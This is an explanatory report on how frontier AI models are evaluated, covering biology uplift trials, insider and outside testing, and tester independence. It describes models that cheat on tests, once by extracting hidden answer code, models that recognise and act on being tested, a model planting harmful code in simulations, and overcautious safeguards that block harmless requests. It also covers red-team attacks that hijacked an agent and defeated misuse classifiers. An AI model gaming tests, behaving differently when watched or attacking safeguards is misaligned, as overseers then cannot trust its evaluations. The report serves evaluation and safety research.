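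The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The team later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, which gave a typical benefit of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

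Zhang and colleagues scored answers, while Hong and colleagues scored living cells and finished samples, so the two studies don't really contradict each other. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they use technical terms that a novice wouldn't know to use. A novice is also less likely than an expert to notice when an answer is wrong. In one of the laboratory tasks, models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

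Automated tests and tests with human users can give different results even before any laboratory work begins. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card from April 2026, a new Claude model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long automated virology tasks. But when people used the same model to write virology protocols, nobody produced a complete one, and the protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

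Laboratory trials are also slow. The METR post, whose author helped run the trial, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology benchmark, but the author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The post proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests are still good guides. That could work for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not for one whose weights are already public.

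Trials of any kind used to be rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported a trial. In it, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon.

Experts can notice things that novices and automatic graders would miss. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios using a version without safeguards and to rate its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic calls this "red teaming", but because the safeguards had been removed, it measured the model's ability. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, so the panel was evidently small enough for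 one person's opinion to affect the results.

In a separate exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' work from the generalists', and one team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. This is some evidence that the model can replace part of an expert's knowledge. However, the plant disease specialists caught a technical trade-off that was missing from the model's output.

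None of this measures whether a member of the public could get such help from the released product, so experts also have to red-team the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues provide some incidental evidence, since 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards on the models of the time. The laboratory trial provides no evidence on this question because its models ran without safety filters.

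### What the biology results contributed to a release

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help somebody with basic technical training make a known weapon, but concluded that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic then released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and offered looser safeguards to vetted life scientists. OpenAI made a similar distinction for its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5, rating it "High" but below "Critical".

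The knowledge tests mattered mainly because they did not rule out the danger from known weapons, which was reason enough for strong safeguards. For new weapons, the expert sessions provided the deciding evidence. Reviewers reported that the model rarely had original ideas, presented overly optimistic plans until challenged, and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Tests of the safeguards help determine whether the model can be released to the public at all.

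Hong and colleagues' result is less useful for a decision about a 2026 model, because it describes models from mid-2025. It does provide a baseline for how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts.

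The judgement about new weapons is also getting harder. In June, Anthropic called it "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, later in September, Anthropic again based its conclusion on weaknesses that the new model still had.

Use after release also reveals the opposite error, blocking people who mean no harm. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring sensitive work such as virology and toxicology.

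### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation affects several methods at once. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. More use alone would not necessarily have helped, since heavier users of AI did no better in the cell culture task, but more skilled users might have achieved more with the same models.

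The same weakness can affect an entire set of tests. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards for its expert sessions and several of its automated biology scores. This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, and Anthropic suspects that it showed some of the model's scientific weaknesses more strongly than the final version. If the early version was slightly weaker, agreement between the expert sessions and the automated tests is weaker evidence.

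Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting their prompts until the model does well on a particular set of questions, its score will be higher than it would be on new questions. The international network therefore advises testers to divide the questions into separate groups: two to five for exploring, roughly 70–80% of the total for adjusting their method, and the remaining 20–30% for the score they report.

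### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its family.

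Because the researchers asked the question directly, these scores show that models can recognise tests when prompted, but not how often they consider this unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues point out that recognition could distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. It might also hide an ability, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Models can recognise capability tests too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly guessed which test it was taking while working on BrowseComp, a public web-research benchmark.

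The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The difference might have another cause, since the episodes that looked more artificial might also have looked more obviously dangerous. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

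Experiments that change a model's recognition of a test are better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested, and that in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed such remarks in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, in which case editing the writing would change little. For the same reason, counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

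*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* therefore raises the possibility that awareness of being tested explains part of the reduction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

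### Models that cheat

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

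The result depended heavily on what METR did with the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, though finding the hidden answer takes some skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

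METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If METR missed some of the cheating, even the lowest estimate could be too high.

The cheating was also evidence of a bad tendency. METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported related incidents, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A better score on a test of tendencies can therefore mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

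To reduce cheating, the network advises testers to cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolate the test environment, and scan transcripts for shortcuts. It also asks them to report any signs that the model recognised that it was being tested. The scanners are usually language models, so people need to check a sample of their findings.

### When a second test helps

The case for combining methods is that one test will catch what another misses. Combining them helps less when the tests miss the same things.

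Suppose 1,000 models are dangerous and each test has a false-negative rate of 20%. The first test misses 200 of them. If the tests' misses are independent, a second test misses 40 of those 200, and a third misses eight of those 40.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 models recognise every test and behave well in all of them. Each test misses those 100 and one in nine of the other 900, so it still misses 200 in total. The two tests together miss the same 100 plus 900 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 11 more. That makes about 111 dangerous models, almost three times as many as with independent misses. A third test only reduces the number to about 101, and further tests with the same weakness cannot bring it below 100.

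In general, if a share c of dangerous models defeats every test, and each test independently misses a share q of the rest, the share that gets past k tests is:

c + (1 − c) × q^k

More tests shrink the second term but leave c untouched. To reduce c, testers need a method that doesn't have the same weakness.

Nobody knows c for today's tests, and nobody can work it out from the error rates of individual tests. Researchers could estimate it by training models with a known hidden flaw and running several methods on each. They already build such models to study hidden objectives and deception that survives safety training. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely a planted flaw resembles one that arises by accident.

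The benefit also depends on what the developer does when only one test raises an alarm. In the independent case, a developer that acts on either alarm misses 4% of dangerous models, while one that waits for both misses 36%, which is worse than using one test alone. Acting on either alarm also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and these errors are independent too, the pair flags 19%.

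Anthropic's biology decision shows how much this choice matters. The company used two automated tests that it considered relevant to new weapons. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the benchmark for notable capability on one and the lower of two such benchmarks on the other, but the experts still found disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic followed the experts, which is defensible because it had described the automated tests as early indicators that were "necessary but insufficient". But adding human judgement made the overall process more permissive than it would have been if Anthropic had acted on any alarm.

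Testers should therefore choose methods with different weaknesses, rather than just more methods. A second biology quiz adds little to the first. The METR post notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, so even tests in different fields may overlap. A laboratory trial complements a quiz better because the model receives ordinary questions from people doing real work, and so has fewer cues that it is being tested. However, the result also depends on how well those people use the model. Monitoring real use has a similar advantage but comes later, and inspecting the model's internals relies less on its outward behaviour.

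Methods that look different can still depend on the same source. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of its own tests. If Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5.1, the scores, questionnaire and interview could all have been wrong in the same direction, and the few tests METR ran itself would have been the main chance to notice. About three weeks after that assessment, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one of its own tests and on Anthropic's answers. It published these observations in November (METR, 2026).

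## Why both insiders and outsiders should test

The G7 code calls for both internal and external testing but gives no reasons for using both. The usual argument is that a developer's own staff know the system and can test it at every stage of training, but they have blind spots, and their employer makes money when a model passes. Outsiders bring other methods, sometimes have expertise that a company can't hire, and are more credible to the public. If all this is true, each group contributes something the other can't, though the evidence is stronger for some of these premises than for others.

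### What only insiders can do

Some tests need equipment that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released the weights of its open model gpt-oss in 2025, it ran its own worst-case retraining to find out whether somebody could make the model dangerous in biology or hacking. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), experiments on this scale need infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside the major AI companies, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. Their comments changed the final retraining procedure, and OpenAI gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

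Insiders can also build tests from records of real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a simulation from more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could not have built this test without the company's records.

OpenAI also runs an alignment evaluation that can block a new model before staff start using it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* cites Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as one of the evaluators who want outsiders to start testing during training too. For now, insiders do most of this early testing.

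### What insiders miss

People who design both a system and its tests tend to check for the problems they already thought of. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation." VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing test scenarios involves so many choices that no single research team can explore all the useful ideas.

More testing by the same people does little about a blind spot. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an organisation that learns of flaws from automated tests, human red teams and real incidents, each with its own strengths and blind spots. If a flaw that is still open in round t has at least a chance q_t of being resolved in that round, the chance that it survives n rounds is at most:

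(1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_n)

Suppose insiders have a 1% chance of finding and fixing a certain flaw in each round of testing. After 50 rounds, there is still about a 61% chance that the flaw remains. If outsiders also test in every round, with an independent 10% chance of finding and fixing it, that falls to about 0.3%. And if the insiders have no chance of finding the flaw, because nobody in the company speaks the language in which it appears, more rounds of insider testing won't help.

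Commercial pressure is harder to demonstrate. It can bias conclusions without anyone lying, because test results often need interpretation. Anthropic may well have been right to dismiss all 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported in Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards, but it also wanted to sell the model. Axios reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model while American companies race to release. Internal teams probably feel some of the same commercial pressure.

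### Three uses for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside assessment into three functions. The Forum is an industry body whose members are the companies under assessment, and it recommends outside testing only "where appropriate". Its division is still useful, because outsiders who perform one function well may contribute nothing to the others.

| Function | What outsiders do | Main weakness |
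|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun the developer's tests, or check its methods and reasoning | They work within the developer's idea of what to test |
| Robustness | Test the model with methods of their own, or attack its safeguards | The quality depends heavily on who does it |
| Supplementation | Add missing expertise or extra staff to the developer's own testing | It is less of a check on the developer's claims |

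Checks to confirm a result can be modest, such as asking whether a quiz about germs measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Rerunning a test can reveal scoring errors or show that a small change in wording changes the result. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own researchers and one by METR. Internal reviewers can challenge their colleagues' reasoning as sharply as anyone, but they work for the same company as the people they are reviewing.

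In robustness testing, outsiders choose the method. If they reach the developer's conclusion using a different method, the conclusion becomes more credible, provided the two methods don't share a weakness.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for supplementing a company's own testing with outside expertise. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company can't learn which questions are dangerous just by hiring a physicist. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to build a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. Neither side could have built it alone, because Anthropic had the model and engineers but lacked the government's classified knowledge. Anthropic now uses the classifier on conversations with Claude and says that early data suggest it works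 well.

### A rival's tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, and neither company's models did best on every test. The Claude models were best at following the operator's instructions over conflicting user requests, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts.

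According to OpenAI, the weaknesses that Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. Anthropic did bring new scenarios, with tests for whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and "spirituality and gratitude", which OpenAI found valuable as a check on how its models behaved outside the areas it prioritised. The exchange is therefore good evidence that outsiders bring different methods, but only weak evidence that they find serious faults the developer has missed.

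OpenAI's tests of the Claude models also show the difficulty of testing a model you don't know well. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for errors by its automatic grader. In another, OpenAI reused conversations that its red-teamers had developed against particular models, so it may have missed weaknesses in the Claude models. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. All the models were already public, so the findings could not have delayed their launch.

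### What government testers found in 2025

The American and British government institutes did find serious faults that same year. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. CAISI had early access, and it later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, these would have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where they had logged in.

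At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. Its team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the team's mix of conventional security and AI expertise, and says the company fixed the problem within one business day. The product was already on sale, so pre-release tests had presumably missed the attack.

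UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults were in the product's configuration, where harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would not have found them. OpenAI had also put its biological safeguards through three other testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours, so extensive testing by some groups evidently still left faults for others to find.

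By the end, a general attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of the classifiers that guard its models. The testers developed one attack that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company restructured its safeguards in response, instead of only blocking that attack. The testers also built a program that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak until it was effective.

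These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. NIST confirmed that CAISI's work led the companies to make concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Nobody knows what the developers' own staff would have found if given the same extra months.

The outsiders also had a lot of help from insiders. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. Anthropic supplied design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. OpenAI notes that real attackers would have found some of the failures much harder to reach. The cases are good evidence for using both groups together, but we can learn little from them about how outsiders would have done without help.

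### The hardest cyber range

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help. In September, the company released GPT-6 Astra and rated it "Critical".

UK AISI later tested the claim by its own method, using a cyber range called Zero Energy that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no planted weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

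| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The counts, times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold. They don't prove it, because the range had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the test used one simulated network, while OpenAI's definition requires "many" real systems.

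In another outside test, Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none of the "Elite" ones. Both testers found a sharp increase in ability, but only Irregular's test was hard enough to show the limits of that ability.

The case doesn't clearly show that outsiders are necessary. OpenAI had reached the unwelcome conclusion by itself months earlier, so commercial pressure had not hidden it. UK AISI added a second method and the credibility of a body that doesn't sell the model. The outsiders were not better forecasters. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

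OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but outside tests also found it behaving badly. Later in September, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model had invented false identities and planted harmful code in mock open-source projects. The simulations did not reach any real system. Both findings can be true because a model can behave better than its predecessor on one company's tasks and still behave badly in another organization's simulation. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have had a more favorable view of the model than someone who also saw the outside results.

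### Who counts as a different tester

Two teams of machine-learning engineers may well try the same things even if they work for different companies. An outside team helps most when its members know something the internal team doesn't.

Domain experts can recognise dangerous answers that look harmless to others, and harmless answers that look dangerous. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a model that refused nothing. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice and an expert like themselves. Expertise also helps testers attack the safeguards. For example, a chemist can write the same compound in several notations, and a filter may not recognise them all.

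Generalists are a better guide to what an ordinary customer will do, since experts tend to get more out of a model than most people would. The Frontier Model Forum advises that people testing a widely available model also consider what unsophisticated users could achieve through persistence alone.

Speakers of other languages can find failures that an English-speaking team cannot notice. A Hausa speaker, for example, can judge whether an answer in Hausa is dangerous or merely garbled, a difference that a translation may lose. An earlier review of the field noted that most red-teaming takes place only in English.

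Bug-bounty hunters come from a wide range of backgrounds. In Anthropic's experience, they send in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Bounty results are hard to interpret as evidence because hunters get nothing for failed attempts and have little reason to record them. A month with few reports may mean that the system is strong, that the reward is too small or that few hunters were testing.

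A system can affect people who never use it. Suppose a council uses an assistant to summarise applications for disability benefits. An engineer might class a missing detail about somebody's medication as a minor error, but an applicant would know that it could cost them a month's income. Affected people are most useful as testers at the start, when the organisers decide what counts as a failure.

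The evidence that varied testers find different failures is suggestive at best. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent needed two kinds of expertise, but it is a single case, and Anthropic's remark about bounties is an observation from practice. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a mathematical model of searching for software flaws to compare several kinds of searcher, including an AI system that is exactly as creative as humans but ten times faster. In the model, more creative searchers find more flaws even when they are slower, and they keep finding them for longer. This favours adding a tester with new ideas over running an old attack program for another week, although the result comes from a model rather than from a study of people.

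A direct test would give teams with different backgrounds the same system and the same number of hours, then compare the flaws they found. Anthropic has already built much of what this would need. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked teams who did not know the aim to investigate it. If the trainers planted ten flaws of different kinds and the teams included a linguist, a nurse and a burglar-alarm engineer, the organisers could see who found which flaws.

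### Estimating how many flaws remain

Comparing two teams' lists of flaws can also give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the software version, in which one team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed while a second team searches the same code. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total number of flaws, known as the Lincoln index.

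Take some invented numbers. Insiders find 40 flaws and outsiders find 30, of which 10 are on both lists. The insiders had therefore found 10 of the outsiders' 30, or one third. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the insiders have found about one third of the total, so the total is about 120. In general, with n₁ flaws on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

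The two teams have found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 60 that nobody has found. The estimate is sensitive to chance. An overlap of 8 flaws would have given an estimated total of 150, and an overlap of 12 would have given 100.

The calculation assumes that if one team finds a flaw, the other team is no more likely to find it than any other flaw. This assumption fails when the testers are similar. Suppose there are 120 flaws, but 60 of them appear only in languages that neither team speaks. Of the other 60, the insiders find 40 and the outsiders find 30. If their searches are otherwise independent, about 40 × 30 / 60 = 20 flaws will be on both lists. The estimated total is then 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 different flaws and believe that only 10 remain, when the true number is 70.

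The same thing happens in milder form whenever some flaws are easier than others for both teams. If p is the insiders' chance of finding a given flaw and q is the outsiders' chance, the estimate comes out at roughly:

true total × (average p × average q) / (average of p × q)

When the same flaws are easy for both teams to find, the average of p × q is larger than the product of the averages, so the estimate is too low. In the language example, p averages 1/3 and q averages 1/4, so the product of the averages is 1/12. The average of p × q is 1/6, twice as large, so the estimate is half the true total.

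Cooperation causes the opposite error. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving attackers a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste effort rediscovering them, and Anthropic did this for the government testers. This is sensible if the aim is to find new flaws, but it removes most of the overlap between the testers' findings, so the formula would give a huge total, or none at all if nothing overlaps. The estimate only works if at least some of the testers don't know what the others have found.

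Applying the method to AI raises other difficulties. Both teams must test the same version, but OpenAI was changing its safeguards between meetings with UK AISI. Someone must also decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks count as one flaw or two. And there may be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, found no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered flaws in ordinary software is limited in practice. He therefore favours repairing flaws quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in, while still working to reduce the number of flaws. This advice seems to apply at least as well to language models, which accept almost any text as input.

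The method is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how many flaws remain. If two teams searched separately and their lists barely overlap, they have probably missed many flaws. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain, because the teams may simply think alike.

### Duplication, cost, scarce testers and delay

It is useful for outside testers to repeat some of the developer's work, because this catches errors and supplies the overlap needed for an estimate. Critics can reasonably complain about duplication, but nobody needs to repeat everything. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors usually rerun only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Outside testers can also divide the work. When the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they ran what NIST called "separate but complementary tests".

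Shared standards could save more effort by letting a developer commission one assessment that several customers or regulators accept. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found to turn international standards into practical specifications for assessments. But if everyone runs the same tests, they may all miss the same flaws.

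Cost is a more serious objection to some tests than to others. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, at the median price, come to about $2,000 in model usage. Building the range cost more, because it took five months of skilled work. Realistic tests can also require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

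The usual reply is to match the depth of testing to the risk. The Forum suggests that a few targeted checks may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near or past one may also need outsiders to test it with their own methods. This is reasonable, but someone must first measure how far the model is from the threshold, and that is usually the developer.

The shortage of good evaluators is probably the hardest problem to solve with money alone. Few organisations can do the work, and few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at elicitation. The AI Security Institute says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, which is respectable for one institute but small compared with the number of models companies release. An unskilled outside team may also do harm if it finds nothing and a system card reports that result.

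Developers could relieve part of the shortage. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with strict usage limits, which they reach before they have tried all their ideas. Raising the limits would let existing testers do more. For tests that need huge computing resources, outsiders can review the method, as they did for gpt-oss. Governments can pay for permanent staff, and OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI, arguing that no American state could fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access.

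Outside testing can also delay a release, which costs the developer sales and keeps a useful product from customers. Starting the tests earlier shortens the delay. UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 ran alongside development for months and covered two launches, so the testers did not have to learn the system from scratch each time. Developers can also fix flaws quickly, as OpenAI did with those in ChatGPT Agent.

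But some tests need a minimum amount of time, however well the parties plan. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on the Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours or more. A tester who had to stop each run after a day would have recorded more failures than successes, and might have reported that the range was still safe from the model.

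## What makes an outside tester independent

An outside tester may still depend on the developer for money, access to the model and permission to publish. A tester counts as independent only if the developer doesn't control the methods, conclusions or publication, and in many arrangements the developer has partial control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually share non-public information with outsiders through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

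To judge a tester's independence, readers need to know who chose the tester, who pays, who set the scope, what other interests the tester has, who can change or block the report, and what the developer can do to a tester it dislikes.

### Choosing and paying the tester

A developer that chooses its own tester can choose a lenient one. It can also hire several testers and publish only the most favorable report, which misleads readers even if every tester is honest.

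Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious fault. A good tester finds the fault 70% of the time if it exists, and never reports one that doesn't. If a single tester finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault falls to about 23%:

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.23

Now suppose the developer quietly hires three such testers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. If the fault exists, the chance that at least one tester misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is about 40%. The public sees the same report in both cases and cannot tell which figure applies.

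Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from choosing an auditor because they expect a favourable report. A public list of every test a developer commissions would also help, because readers could see which reports were missing.

Paying testers can subtly weaken their independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. This rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a contractor still has a reason to want the next contract. A small firm that earns half its income from one developer has a lot to lose by annoying it.

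Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes paying testers from a common fund, with initial capital from the Frontier Model Forum and contributions from the frontier companies. Testers would then depend less on any single company, though they would still depend on the industry as a whole. Philanthropic funding would avoid that dependence, but the same proposal calls it "unpredictable and insufficient".

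### Setting the scope

Outside testers can do careful work on a question that hardly matters. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* recounts a Stanford workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". If a company hires outsiders to run its tests, it no longer grades itself, but it still writes the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected.

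In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two terms that OpenAI's document relies on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states the assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk.

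OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, from training to public release. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether the company kept to the conditions in its safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions. OpenAI also wants outsiders to attack its safeguards with grey-box access, meaning they could see or adjust some of the system's internals.

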